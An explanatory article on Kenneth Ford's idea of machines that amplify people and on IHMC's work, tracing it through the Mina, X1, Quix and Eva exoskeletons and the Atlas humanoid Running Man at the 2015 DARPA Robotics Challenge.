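# Kenneth Ford on robots that extend people: IHMC's exoskeletons and humanoids

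## What is a cognitive prosthesis, and how did the idea come to include robots?

Kenneth Ford is an American computer scientist and the founder of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), a not-for-profit in Pensacola, Florida. The Florida Inventors Hall of Fame's *2017 Inductees* page calls him a co-founder of IHMC. The institute started in 1990 as a research unit of the University of West Florida, where Ford taught computer science, and later became an independent institute of the state university system. In January 1997 NASA asked Ford to develop and direct a centre for information technology at its Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley. He returned to IHMC in 1999 and chaired the NASA Advisory Council from 2008 to 2011. In January 2025, after more than 34 years in charge of IHMC, he took an emeritus role and Morley Stone succeeded him as chief executive, according to Rick's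 Blog's *Dr. Ken Ford steps down as IHMC CEO*. By then IHMC's main research areas were AI and human cognition; robotics and exoskeletons; and healthspan, resilience and performance.

IHMC was founded on an idea about thinking, so robots and exoskeletons are an unexpected product for it. Ford takes AI to mean "amplified intelligence", computing that increases what people can do, and he judges it by how well the person and the machine perform together. A cognitive prosthesis is a computational system of this kind that extends human thinking as eyeglasses extend sight. Ford, the philosopher Clark Glymour and the computer scientist Patrick Hayes used the term as the title of a column, "Cognitive Prostheses", in *AI Magazine*, Vol. 18 No. 3 (1997).

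### The case against imitation

The idea grew out of criticism of the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. As most readers understand the test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Many researchers came to see passing it as the goal of AI. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford urged the field to give up that goal.

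Part of their objection concerned experimental design. A machine passes when the judge detects no difference, and that result is hard to interpret because the machine may be intelligent or the judge may have asked the wrong questions. The test also gives no credit for partial progress, since a player who makes mistakes in a tenth of what he says will nearly always lose. It also rewards concealment, as when one winner of the Loebner competition, a contest based on the test, sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then corrected it at human typing speed.

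Hayes and Ford also saw little practical need to build artificial people, because the world already has plenty of people and can produce more. Researchers who gave up that goal, they wrote, could instead build machines of superhuman ability to "amplify and support our own cognitive abilities". They compared this to hydraulic machinery adding to the strength of a worker's arms.

Ford and Hayes (1997), in *What's Wrong With HAL?*, applied this to chess. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, was playing IBM's computer Deep Blue and felt that he was defending the honour of the human race. Ford and Hayes suggested seeing the match instead as a contest between Kasparov and a man who used Deep Blue to help him choose his moves. The man knew very little chess, but with the tool he could trouble the champion. They argued that a tool must differ from its user in some way, because people build tools to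 do what they cannot do unaided. In their reading, HAL, the murderous ship's computer in the film *2001*, went wrong because its designers had made it too human. It had friends and secrets, it had to lie, and the suspicion that followed drove it mad.

Ford has most often compared AI to artificial flight. Birds were once the only heavy things known to fly, so would-be aviators copied their feathers, flapping and sometimes beaks. Hayes and Ford conceded that this made sense while nobody knew which features mattered. Progress came when the Wright brothers separated the problem into parts, such as lift, lateral stability and the ratio of power to weight, and solved each by whatever means worked. Experimenters discovered the aerofoil with artificial flyers and only later recognised one in a gull's wing. *Cognitive Orthoses* (Ford, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) likens scoring machines against human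 performance to complaining that aircraft do not land in trees.

In 1995 Hayes and Ford thought that human conversation might always remain beyond computers. Chatbots now converse fluently because their makers trained models to predict text that people had written, which is a fairly direct form of imitation. Copying the natural example has therefore been more productive in AI than it was in aviation. That weakens the claim that imitation misdirects research. It weakens the claim about purpose much less, since most people who use a chatbot want help with a task and do not care whether it could pass for a person.

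### The person and the machine as one system

In an interview with Astrobiology Magazine, also published by Energy Daily as *The AI Problem, Interview With Ken Ford* (2004), Ford described IHMC's theme as human-centred computing, by which he meant adapting machines to their users. "The human is part of the system," he said, and he was interested in how well people and machines performed together. Machines therefore had to "fit us physically, cognitively, and perhaps even socially".

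His example of a poor fit was the computer he was typing on. He regarded it as his cognitive prosthesis and would have been lost without it, but it held almost no information about people, while he had to know a great deal about it and had trained himself to use its keyboard. People would not notice a well-fitting device while using it, just as they don't notice eyeglasses when looking through them.

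By 2015 fit had become the central criterion. Ford and his co-authors, Hayes, Glymour and the computer scientist James Allen, wrote that goodness of fit determines a system's performance more than any other single characteristic, whether the system is a pair of glasses, a wooden leg or software. They distinguished species fit, which is possible where a human function varies so little that one design suits most people, from individual fit, which is necessary where the differences between people matter. For example, a door handle suits nearly every hand, but a lens has to match one person's eye. They offered no measurements to support ranking fit above every other characteristic, so the claim is best read as a design principle. It does imply, testably, that a stronger motor or a better program should improve performance little if the device suits its user badly.

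In *A contribution to the theory and practice of cognitive prostheses*, Neufeld, Callele and colleagues complained that Ford and Hayes had described few working systems, and then built one. Their software helps anatomists trace the outlines of organs in cross-sectional images of the body, a slow job that automatic methods often get wrong. As the user moves the mouse, the program draws the outline and colours it by confidence: blue where it treats the line as settled, white where the line is probably right and yellow where it is doubtful. The user sees an error as it forms and corrects it immediately, or switches to tracing by hand. Neufeld and his co-authors reasoned that even the worst case would take no more effort than manual tracing. They also described the person and the software as equal partners, which goes a little further than Ford and Hayes, who had called Deep Blue a tool.

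In *cognitive prosthetics, expert systems*, McCarty (2019) quoted Edwin Hutchins's book *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) to an online group of humanities scholars. Hutchins, a cognitive anthropologist, noted that people commonly say information technology amplifies cognitive abilities, and argued that tools change the task instead. Someone who writes a shopping list does not gain a stronger memory, just as the man who sat opposite Kasparov did not become better at chess. The shopper writes and reads instead of remembering.

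Ford's insistence on the whole system partly answers this objection, because he claims that the person and machine do better together, not that the person does better unaided. But it also makes "amplification" a loose term. Almost any machine that works under someone's direction improves what the two achieve together, even if the machine does nearly all of the job. This looseness matters a good deal for robots, though little for eyeglasses.

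### Why "prosthesis" became "orthosis"

Ford still used the older word in 2009, when he gave a lecture at Louisiana State University titled *Toward Cognitive Prostheses*. In the 2015 essay, he and his co-authors preferred "orthosis" and explained the difference in a note. An orthosis helps correct or amplify an ability a person already has, while a prosthesis replaces a missing one.

Ford called eyeglasses an "ocular prosthesis" in 2004, but the 2015 essay calls them "ocular orthoses". The essay does not discuss the earlier usage. The term probably changed because glasses help only people who can see, so "prosthesis" was, strictly speaking, wrong. "Orthosis" also suits the essay's argument better, because an ability must exist before it can be amplified.

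The authors did not drop the word "prosthesis" altogether. They hoped for devices that would "enhance and restore" thinking in people whose minds had suffered from age, injury or very small strokes, and restoring a lost memory is close to replacing it. The forerunners they named were writing, the abacus (which they called an arithmetical prosthesis) and the memory aid that the American engineer Vannevar Bush had imagined.

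### From the mind to the body

Machines that extend the body came first in one sense, because they were the familiar examples used to explain how computers could extend thought. In 1995 the model for amplified thinking was hydraulic power, and in 1997 Ford and Hayes compared intelligent machines to the steam shovel, which extended the muscles' ability to dig dirt. They added that the relationship between person and machine is similar whether the task is loading coal or playing chess.

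In a 2004 interview, Ford listed "human strength and endurance amplifying devices" and robots inspired by biology among IHMC's active research. He did not yet extend the idea of a cognitive prosthesis to include them. His definition covered only intellectual capacities, and the abstract of his 2009 lecture refers to "cognitive or perceptual prostheses" but not physical ones.

Physical orthoses appear in a 2015 special issue of *AI Magazine* (Vol. 36, No. 4) on cognitive orthoses, which opens with the essay by Ford and his co-authors. Three of Ford's colleagues at IHMC, Peter Neuhaus, Anil Raj and William Clancey, wrote a second introduction that included a "sensorimotor physical" level of orthosis. Two of the issue's articles belong to that level, and most of the others deal with learning, search engines and online news.

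Contreras-Vidal, Kilicarslan and colleagues (2015), in *Human-Centered Design of Wearable Neuroprostheses and Exoskeletons*, describe brain-machine interfaces, which turn recorded brain activity into commands for a powered limb or exoskeleton. Their main example records brain activity without surgery and uses it to drive an exoskeleton for people with paraplegia. They want little mismatch between what the person and the machine can do, which amounts to Ford's criterion of fit. Engineers class many exoskeletons as orthoses, but by the definition in Ford's note, a device that moves paralysed legs works as a prosthesis because it replaces a missing ability.

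The other article concerns robots for physical therapy. *Control Strategies and Artificial Intelligence in Rehabilitation Robotics* (Novak and Riener, 2015) covers software that deliberately makes an exercise harder by resisting the patient's movement or exaggerating the patient's errors. Such a robot reduces what the person can do during the exercise, in the hope that the person will later do more without it. Eyeglasses, by contrast, help only while they are worn. Novak and Riener also discuss robots that only talk to patients or show them what to do, so even at the physical level the issue included machines that nobody wears. They count greater autonomy for the robot among the field's open problems.

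IHMC also broadened the idea in its description of itself. Visit Pensacola's *Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition*, an undated page on the city's tourism site, includes a text in which the institute says its approach often produces systems that "can be regarded as cognitive, physical, or perceptual orthoses". The text closely follows Ford's 2009 abstract, with the same comparison to eyeglasses and an identical sentence about exploiting the strengths of human and machine and mitigating their weaknesses. However, it replaces "prostheses" with "orthoses" and adds "physical". It lists humanoid robotics and exoskeletons among IHMC's research areas. The institute says "often", so it is not claiming that every one of its robots is an orthosis.

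Ford came closest to making the step himself in a question-and-answer profile, University of West Florida's *Dr. Ken Ford*, which dates from 2015 or later because it mentions an award from that year. He says there that IHMC explores ways to "amplify and extend human cognition, perception, locomotion and resilience". A 2019 biography at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University describes IHMC's aim in the same four nouns. An earlier biography, on the conference page EMBC's *Kenneth Ford, Ph.D*, mentions only "cognitive and perceptual capacities", not locomotion. That page also has the abstract of a talk in which Ford set out the flight comparison and then closed with lessons from IHMC's work in a robotics contest, but the abstract contains no argument connecting the theory to the robots.

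Ford himself extended the idea of amplification to the body, though only briefly and in describing his institute's work. The vocabulary of physical orthoses comes from IHMC's text and from Neuhaus, Raj and Clancey. Ford does not call a humanoid robot an orthosis in any of these sources.

### Robots that people wear and robots that stand apart

A powered exoskeleton is a wearable robot with motors that help or resist the movement of the wearer's joints. IHMC's exoskeletons include Mina and the X1, which it developed with NASA. Ford's vocabulary applies to them almost literally. The device acts on limbs the wearer already has, the person and the machine have to move together, and a frame of the wrong size physically fits badly.

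A humanoid robot is a separate machine with a roughly human form, which allows it to use places and tools made for people. IHMC's humanoid came second in the June 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC), a US defence research agency's contest for disaster-response robots. People can direct such a robot through supervised autonomy, in which they choose and check its actions while the robot works out and performs the movements. Because the robot does not touch the operator's body, fit can only mean how well the displays and controls suit the operator.

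A humanoid robot is more like a steam shovel than like eyeglasses. A steam shovel extends what its driver can dig, even though the driver doesn't wear it. But it does nothing useful once the driver lets go of the levers, whereas a humanoid can carry on with part of the job. The robot's human shape is also awkward for Ford, because in his history of flight, the people who copied birds failed to fly.

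## How do IHMC's exoskeletons extend the body, and how well do they work?

IHMC's first wearable robots were for people with working legs. IHMC's *Exoskeleton Publications* lists a 2004 paper on the RoboKnee, an exoskeleton meant to increase strength and endurance in walking, and another from that year on concepts for underwater swimming exoskeletons. The RoboKnee fits the "strength and endurance amplifying devices" that Ford mentioned in a 2004 interview. According to *Team IHMC at the 2020 Cybathlon* (Peterson, Daniel and colleagues, 2022), the institute concentrated on people with spinal cord injuries from 2010. It has returned to able-bodied wearers only in recent years.

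Mark Daniel, who lost the ability to walk after a complete spinal cord injury at 18, has used all four of the exoskeletons that IHMC built for paralysed people. He is in excellent physical condition and co-authored the papers on the two latest machines. Most of what IHMC has published about how these exoskeletons feel to wear therefore comes from one unusually capable user who helped to design them.

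### Mina

In 2011, Ford and his colleagues unveiled Mina, a frame worn on the back and around the legs. Computer-controlled motors at the hips and knees moved the wearer's legs, and the wearer used forearm crutches to stay upright.

In *Design and evaluation of Mina*, Neuhaus, Noorden and colleagues (2011) describe testing the exoskeleton with two people with complete spinal cord injuries. After a few hours of training, they could walk at up to 0.20 metres per second, about 15% of a normal walking pace. The researchers reported that using Mina was not physically taxing and took little mental effort, since the users could talk and keep eye contact as they walked. That comes close to Ford's standard for a well-fitting device, which is that people stop noticing it, but two users are too few to show how well Mina would suit other people.

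Before using IHMC's Mina exoskeleton, neither user had walked upright since becoming paralysed, according to The O&P EDGE's *Nonprofit Research Institute Unveils Robotic Exoskeleton* (2011). In IHMC's press release, Ford praised Mina's "remarkable results in enabling upright mobility". He was describing the recovery of a lost ability. IHMC mentioned adding to human strength only in its plans for later versions.

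### X1, the exoskeleton built with NASA

X1, which NASA announced in 2012, weighs 57 pounds (26 kg) and has ten joints. Motors drive four of them, at the hips and knees, moving the legs only forwards and backwards. The other six are passive and let the wearer sidestep, turn and flex the feet. The wearer or a technician can lock the passive joints or leave them free.

The machine builds on IHMC's earlier exoskeletons and on Robonaut 2, a NASA humanoid robot that was working aboard the International Space Station. In *X1*, a 2013 paper by engineers from NASA, its contractor Oceaneering and IHMC, Rea, Beck and colleagues say that Robonaut supplied the safety systems, the basic design of the actuators, the communications and the motor electronics. NASA's announcement names Mina as the earlier exoskeleton, while Rea and colleagues name the Mobility Assist Exoskeleton, which preceded the new machine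 and drove its joints in a similar way. Both it and the new machine have a spring between the motor and the joint. The spring's stretch shows how much force is passing through it, so the software can control how hard a joint pushes as well as where it moves.

That control lets X1 both help paralysed people to walk and give astronauts something to exercise against. The same motor can do both because its torque, or turning force, can act with the joint's movement or against it. The power it adds or absorbs is the torque multiplied by the speed at which the joint turns. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a knee motor applies 40 newton-metres (N·m) while the knee straightens at 1 radian per second, or about 57 degrees per second. The motor adds 40 watts if the torque acts with the movement and absorbs 40 watts if it acts against it. If the movement takes 100 watts in all, the wearer's muscles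 supply 60 watts in the first case and 140 in the second. If the wearer's leg muscles supply nothing, all 100 watts must come from somewhere else.

The proposal to use X1 in space relied on its resisting mode. Astronauts lose muscle and bone in weightlessness. The station's main strength machine can load them with up to 600 pounds, but it is bulky and needs a large system to isolate its vibrations. An astronaut wearing X1 would set the start and end of a leg extension and choose a resistance. X1 could also load a muscle more heavily while it lengthens than while it shortens, which builds more muscle and is hard to do with the station's conventional machines. Its sensors would send strength measurements to doctors on Earth.

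Rea and colleagues reported two sets of tests. In January 2013, eight people bent and straightened their knees on X1 and on a Biodex, NASA's standard machine for measuring muscle strength. Across repeated tests, X1's peak torque readings were about as consistent as the Biodex's. In June 2013, researchers began using MRI scans to study an experimental powered ankle, and their preliminary data suggested that heel raises against it worked the calf muscles. These results support using X1 to measure strength and exercise muscles, but they do not show that training in it would prevent the physical losses of a long flight.

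X1 appears never to have flown in space. Rea and colleagues described its use there as a proposal, and in 2015 NASA was offering the design to companies for licensing. The exercise work continued with other machines, including one for a mission to Mars. Ford and a co-host interviewed Neuhaus about that machine in *Peter Neuhaus talks about exoskeletons, robotics, and the development of exercise technologies*, an episode of IHMC's podcast STEM-Talk.

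On Earth, people with disabilities used X1 as a research device. Daniel stood and walked in it at IHMC. In Houston, researchers hoped to use it to retrain the brains of people recovering from strokes. In the University of Houston's article *A High-Flying Collaboration Reaches Back to Earth* (September 2013), the person wearing it was Roger Rovekamp, an Oceaneering engineer who helped to develop it. *An integrated neuro-robotic interface for stroke rehabilitation* (He, Nathan and colleagues, 2014) then showed that leg movements could be worked out from electrical signals on the scalp while someone walked in X1. The paper called this a first step towards controlling the machine by brain activity, and still described X1 as a potential tool for treatment. There is no sign that clinics adopted it.

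### Mina v2 and the 2016 Cybathlon

The Cybathlon is an international contest in which people with disabilities compete using advanced assistive devices. In its exoskeleton race in Zurich in October 2016, paralysed pilots had ten minutes to attempt six everyday tasks, such as getting up from a sofa and climbing stairs. IHMC built Mina v2 for the race in about nine months, to fit one man. *Stepping Forward with Exoskeletons* (Griffin, Cobb and colleagues, 2017) describes a 34 kg machine with six motors, at the hips, knees and ankles.

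The powered ankles were new to the race. The ankle supplies roughly 40–50% of the power that drives the body forward in ordinary walking, but the best-known commercial exoskeletons had only a spring there. Mina v2 pushed off with its rear foot at each step. Daniel chose a type of movement with a thumb joystick on his right crutch and pulled a trigger to start each step. On flat ground he took a 0.4-metre step every 1.4 seconds, a speed of 0.29 metres per second.

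The motors followed planned movements and did not adapt to the ground. The engineers had planned to borrow more yielding control software from IHMC's humanoid robots, but they ran out of time. Neuhaus (2017) explained in *IHMC's experience competing in the Cybathlon compared to the DARPA robotics challenge* that Daniel, the pilot, did all of the closed-loop control, noticing when he was tipping or off course and correcting it. The team settled on the movements early, even where they were imperfect, because Daniel could learn to compensate for a machine that always moved the same way. Neuhaus called the event an athletic challenge for a person assisted by technology, and credited the team's success to Daniel's balance, strength and agility.

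Daniel took his first step in Mina v2 eight weeks before leaving for Zurich. He completed five of the six tasks in both of his runs, in 489 and 532 seconds, and won the silver medal. The team had decided in advance to skip the sixth task, a path that tilted sideways, because it put a lot of strain on him. They also made some allowances for the contest, for example by programming the published spacing of the stepping stones into the machine beforehand, which Neuhaus felt was "slightly gaming the system".

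Griffin and colleagues gave the powered ankles much of the credit. Daniel told them that the push-off let him shift weight from his crutches to the exoskeleton, and IHMC was one of two teams to complete the stepping stones. But the winner, ReWalk, had no powered ankles and also climbed the stairs. The ankles may well have saved Daniel effort, as he said, but nobody measured the force on his crutches with and without them. Six years later, Peterson and colleagues still listed that measurement as future work.

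### Quix and the 2020 Cybathlon

Quix had eight motors. The two additional ones moved the legs sideways at the hip, so that the machine could shift Daniel's weight over the standing foot, which he had previously done with his arms. The engineers shaped the leg cuffs from a 3D scan of his body and could adjust the position of the cuffs and motors in 9 mm steps. Daniel still needed crutches. He gave commands using three buttons and a small screen on one crutch handle. The screen showed only the actions possible at that moment, and a single button started every movement.

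With Quix he finished fourth in 6 minutes 51 seconds. He climbed and descended the stairs 48 seconds faster than in 2016 and crossed the ramps 11 seconds faster. He told the team that Quix was more comfortable than Mina v2 and took less effort. But the other teams had improved more. No team completed every task in 2016, whereas seven of the nine teams completed a similar course in 2020.

Quix lost most of its time on level ground. Peterson and colleagues give its speed as about 0.25 metres per second, compared with 0.89 reported by the winning team, Angel Robotics. Over the slalom, the rough ground and the tilted path, Daniel was 1 minute 52 seconds slower than the winner, but the rough ground accounted for only 2 seconds of that. On the sofa and the stairs, he spent about half his time using his crutches to shift the machine into a safe position before the next movement.

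The engineers had planned special control methods for the rough ground and the tilted path. Daniel asked to try the ordinary walking pattern first, and he crossed both easily with it. He could predict what the legs would do and throw his upper body into each step. Predictability is part of how well a device fits its user's mind, and here it mattered more than having a more sophisticated program.

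### Eva, for workers who can already walk

IHMC's current exoskeleton, Eva, is intended for people who clean up radioactive waste in heavy protective equipment, sometimes with an air tank on their backs. IHMC's *Exoskeletons for Augmenting Human Performance* describes a suit that powers the hips, knees and ankles while leaving the wearer free to move the hips in other directions. Pressure sensors in the shoes measure how the wearer's weight is spread. The software uses these readings and the joint angles to calculate the torque needed to hold up the suit and equipment, and transfers their weight to the ground. The wearer balances normally and can turn the support up or down. Other programs help with movements such as lifting or pushing, and a machine-learning system recognises the movement and switches between them.

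Squatting is demanding for such software because a knee motor that holds up a load must absorb power as the wearer goes down and add power as the wearer rises. In October 2023 Jared Li, Gwen Bryan and colleagues presented a comparison of control methods for a hip-knee-ankle exoskeleton during squatting. Bryan leads IHMC's exoskeleton team and came from Stanford, where she had worked on adjusting an exoskeleton's assistance using live measurements of the wearer's body. Ford asked her about that method in IHMC's *Gwen Bryan talks about advances in wearable robotic devices and exoskeletons* (2023). The method automates what he calls individual fit by adapting the machine to one person's physiology.

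Eva was first tried outside the laboratory in October 2024, according to Exoskeleton Report's *Weekly News* (2024). Li wore it himself and said in TechEBlog's *IHMC EVA Exoskeleton Wearable Robotic Systems* that feeling what a user would feel was very helpful in developing it. In March 2025 Sandia, the programme's lead laboratory, still placed a powered lower-body exoskeleton, probably Eva, in its earliest stage of development. *Wearables and Robotic Facility Mapping for Worker Safety* (Wheeler, 2025) contrasted it with simpler commercial back and shoulder devices, which workers already used routinely. IHMC's publication list has no exoskeleton paper later than October 2023, so there are no public figures from 2025 or 2026 on whether Eva makes a shift less tiring or prevents injuries.

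### How well do they fit?

IHMC has tried both kinds of fit that Ford and his co-authors described, adjustable and individual. X1 adjusts to anyone from the 5th to the 95th percentile in body size, while Mina v2 and Quix suited one man. Daniel found Mina v2 more comfortable than Mina or X1, which favours individual fit, though Mina v2 also differed from them in motors and gait.

Quix's race result is hard to reconcile with Ford's claim that fit matters most to performance. Daniel said Quix suited him better than Mina v2, but it walked no faster and finished two places lower. If fit means only comfort and ease of control, other factors decided the race, mainly walking speed. The claim still holds if fit also includes the machine's weight and the way it walks, but fit then covers nearly everything about the design.

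Adding motors has not made IHMC's exoskeletons much faster, and the rival exoskeletons that don't need crutches are even slower. The table gives the speeds that Neuhaus, Griffin, Peterson and their colleagues reported. For comparison, people without disabilities prefer to walk at about 1.3 metres per second.

| Exoskeleton | Powered joints | Crutches | Walking speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mina | 4 | Yes | up to 0.20 m/s |
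| Mina v2 | 6 | Yes | 0.29 m/s |
| Quix | 8 | Yes | 0.25 m/s |
| Wandercraft | 12 | No | up to 0.15 m/s |
| REX | 12 | No | up to 0.05 m/s |

The effort required of the user is harder to judge. Mina's users did not find it taxing. One run of the 2020 course left Daniel exhausted, but that course included stairs and steep ramps. Neuhaus wrote that Mina v2 transferred its own weight to the ground, so the pilot did not feel it. That holds while the machine is standing, but when Daniel had to drag Quix into position with his crutches, he was moving about 34 kg with his arms.

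None of these machines was a product with a price, so their cost to a user is unknown. Their batteries also limit how long they can run. Mina v2's battery lasted about two and a half hours, and Quix runs for roughly one hour of heavy use before someone has to change the batteries, according to IHMC's *Exoskeleton for Improving Mobility*. Peterson and colleagues concluded that people will keep preferring wheelchairs until exoskeletons are quick to put on and take off and can move around a home or workplace without strain.

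### Orthosis or prosthesis?

Neuhaus and his co-authors called Mina a "robotic orthosis", following the usual engineering sense of a device worn on a limb that is still there. Ford's 2015 definition depends instead on whether the wearer already has the ability, which makes Mina, Mina v2 and Quix prostheses for stepping. They also rely heavily on abilities the wearer still has, especially balance and arm strength, but do little to increase them. Quix is a partial exception, because the motors that move its hips sideways took over some of the balancing.

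X1's category depends on its wearer and setting. It replaces a missing ability when it moves Daniel's legs, and it would amplify an existing one if it helped an astronaut carry a load on Mars. When it resists an astronaut's legs, it does neither, and any gain comes later, in muscle that the astronaut keeps. Eva is an orthosis by either definition, since it adds force to legs that already work. Of IHMC's exoskeletons, Eva is the closest to what Ford means by amplification, but most published results come from the machines for paralysed people.

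## What did IHMC's humanoid do in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and what did its operators do?

In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, IHMC's humanoid balanced by itself, while operators who could not see it directly decided where it should put its feet and hands. In the exoskeleton Mina v2, by contrast, Mark Daniel kept his own balance while the machine moved his legs.

### The contest

DARPA created the Robotics Challenge in 2012 because robots had been of little use after the Fukushima nuclear disaster the year before. It began with a simulated contest in June 2013. The Trials, with real robots, followed in December 2013, and the finals took place in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015. IHMC won the simulated contest and came second in the other two. *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Spenko, Buerger and Iagnemma, 2018) collects accounts by DARPA's organisers and the teams.

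DARPA gave the best teams in the simulation an Atlas, a hydraulic humanoid built by Boston Dynamics. The version used in the finals stood 1.9 metres tall and weighed 175 kg. IHMC wrote the software that controlled its Atlas and named the robot Running Man.

Twenty-three teams competed in the finals. Each robot had an hour to drive a utility vehicle along a lane, get out, go through a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a plasterboard wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb a short flight of stairs. The surprise was a lever on the first day and a plug on the second. Each task earned one point. DARPA ranked the teams by the better of their two runs and broke ties by the time of the last point scored.

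The robots ran on batteries, without a safety rope. If one fell, its team could go and set it upright but had to wait at least ten minutes before continuing. The operators worked in a garage on the other side of the fairgrounds, according to Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge*.

DARPA also interfered with the connection during the four tasks between the door and the stairs, to imitate radio conditions inside a damaged building. One channel stayed open but carried only 9,600 bits per second, about 30,000 times less than the full link. Camera images and other large files arrived in one-second bursts, separated by blackouts of up to 30 seconds. The blackouts grew shorter during the run and ended after about 45 minutes. A robot that could work for half a minute without instructions could keep going through the early blackouts, while a team that steered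 every movement had to wait. Krotkov and colleagues, writing for the organisers, treated the amount of data exchanged as a rough measure of autonomy.

### Crossing the concrete blocks

For the rubble task, IHMC chose a field of tilted concrete blocks rather than a path strewn with loose debris. Johnson and colleagues on the IHMC team described how the operator and the robot shared the work.

A rotating laser scanner on the robot's head measured the distance to surrounding surfaces. Cameras took ordinary images, and some had wide-angle views to the sides because Atlas could not turn its head. IHMC's software combined the measurements and images into a three-dimensional scene on the screen of John Carff, the primary operator.

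Carff marked a destination and a walking direction, and the software laid out the footsteps. For each footstep, it fitted a flat plane to the nearby laser points and tilted the planned foot to match. This usually gave a reasonable height and angle, but it did not reliably keep the foot away from the edge of a block or stop a toe from catching. The engineers ran out of time to automate that part, so Carff inspected the planned steps and moved the bad ones. These corrections took 44% of the time on the terrain, while the steps themselves took 31%.

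Once Carff approved the steps, the robot carried them out alone, at about two seconds per step. The connection had blackouts, so no operator could have caught a stumble remotely, and the software had to keep the robot balanced on its own. It sent back a measure of stability, which Carff saw on the screen and heard as a beep that quickened as the robot's balance worsened. He could stop the robot before its next movement.

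### How the robot kept its balance

A robot standing still is stable if its centre of mass is above its feet. A moving robot has to allow for its speed as well. IHMC's controller used the capture point, which is the spot on the ground where the robot would have to put its weight in order to come to rest. In a simple model that treats the robot as a single mass at a constant height,

capture point = *x* + *v* × √(*z*/*g*)

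where *x* is the position of the centre of mass, *v* its horizontal velocity, *z* its height and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the centre of mass is 1 metre up and drifting forwards at 0.3 metres per second. The capture point is then about 10 cm ahead of it. If the robot's toes reach 15 cm ahead, it can stop without stepping. At twice the speed the capture point lies 19 cm ahead, beyond the toes, and the robot must take a step or fall.

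The controller planned a path for the capture point through the coming footsteps and corrected any deviation by shifting the pressure under the feet. If the capture point drifted too far forwards, the robot pressed harder on its toes, which pushed the point back. A person balancing a broom on one palm does something similar by moving the hand farther than the broom has tipped. IHMC's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017), the final report by the team's leader, Jerry Pratt, describes the underlying calculation. At every control step, the software searched for joint movements and ground forces that would produce the desired motion without exceeding the available grip, then converted them into a torque for each joint.

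Some of the robot's reactions were automatic. If the capture point strayed more than 4 cm from its planned position while the robot was using its arms, the arms stopped. If it ran more than 5 cm ahead during a step, the robot put its foot down sooner. The robot cut steps short in this way seven times on the second day of the finals, after falls had damaged it. The engineers let the software change the timing of a step but not the foothold, which Carff had approved, because a misplaced foot among the blocks could itself cause a fall.

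### An interface for shared work

IHMC called its approach Coactive Design. The engineers broke each task into small activities and made a table of which ones the person or the robot could perform, and where either could help the other. For the finals, they also measured how often each activity succeeded and how long it took. From these measurements they learned, for instance, that footstep planning was the place to save time on the terrain.

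The method requires an interface that lets the operator see what the robot is doing, predict what it will do next and change it. In *IHMC's 'Running Man' is second best in robotics competition*, Carff described how he predicted the robot's movements. He could place a virtual arm in the scene, preview the path the real arm would take and check for collisions before telling the robot to move.

One recurring problem was that a planned arm movement would spin the robot's hand through a full turn. The software could detect this in advance but not judge whether it was acceptable, so it warned Carff, who was unlikely to foresee the spin but could easily decide whether to allow it. IHMC also had programs to recognise the valve, the drill and the stairs, but left them unused because they were not reliable enough and Carff could find these objects almost instantly.

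During the Trials, IHMC relied on scripts, or prepared sequences of movements. For the finals, the engineers replaced many of these with graphical tools that let Carff assemble a movement on the spot. At the wall, he could change the angle of approach, the starting point and the shape of the cut. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that this was "actually a step backward from a scripted behavior" in terms of autonomy, but they valued the flexibility. Carff therefore did more of the planning in 2015 than in 2013.

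Only Carff sent commands to the robot. Duncan Calvert, the co-pilot, read from a checklist compiled from mistakes made in practice, while Matthew Johnson and Jerry Pratt planned strategy.

### Two falls, then eight points

Running Man scored seven points on the first day and fell twice. It first fell on the concrete blocks, while stepping down from a flat block to a tilted one. Its rear ankle reached the limit of its movement and the robot toppled backwards. The team knew that Atlas had trouble with such steps and could compensate by making it lean forwards and stand taller beforehand, but they did not realise that this step needed the adjustment.

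Practice had made them overconfident. Their own test terrain was 34% higher and 40% longer than the contest's, and the robot had crossed it in every full rehearsal, so the real course looked easy. Johnson and colleagues attributed the fall to the operator, the walking software and the interface. The software could not handle the step, and the interface did not warn of it. An earlier version could have blocked risky steps, but the team had disabled it because operators found it too cautious. Still, choosing safe footholds was the operator's job under IHMC's own division of labour, and Carff and the colleagues watching all approved this foothold.

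The team set the robot upright, and it crossed the blocks on its second attempt. By the time it reached the stairs, the hour was nearly over. A red bar on the screen showed that its foot was badly aligned with the step, and the robot was visibly wobbling. The crew ordered the next step anyway, and the robot fell again. When they reviewed the data, they also found a programming error in the stair-climbing software that none of IHMC's thousands of automated tests had caught.

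The falls had shifted parts of the robot's chest and upset its calibration. On the second day, after repairs, the team went more slowly. At the stairs, Carff repeated steps until the red bar lined up. Running Man completed all eight tasks in 50 minutes 26 seconds, which earned second place and a million dollars. Only two other robots completed every task: the South Korean team KAIST's, which won in 44:28, and Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP, which came third in 55:15.

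After Running Man had won its points, the crew had it walk in a circle on the platform at the top of the stairs. It lurched on a damaged hip and fell. The operators could not hear the crowd yelling, according to Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*.

Seven teams used the same model of Atlas, and their scores ranged from zero to eight, so the hardware cannot explain IHMC's success. Luck did play a part. Johnson and colleagues noted that each of the top six teams placed in the top three on one of the two days, so a longer contest might well have changed the order.

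### What the operators did with the time

The team's record of the second day shows how long the robot moved during each task and how long it stood waiting.

| Task | Robot moving | Robot idle |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1:04 | 0:00 |
| Getting out | 2:01 | 3:09 |
| Door | 1:26 | 1:57 |
| Valve | 2:13 | 3:29 |
| Cutting the wall | 4:21 | 8:36 |
| Surprise task | 2:59 | 5:29 |
| Concrete blocks | 2:08 | 4:49 |
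| Stairs | 1:37 | 5:08 |
| Total | 17:49 | 32:37 |

The robot was idle for 65% of the run. The team attributed that time to the operator assessing the scene, choosing an action and checking the plan. Driving was the exception, because Carff steered continuously with the arrow keys.

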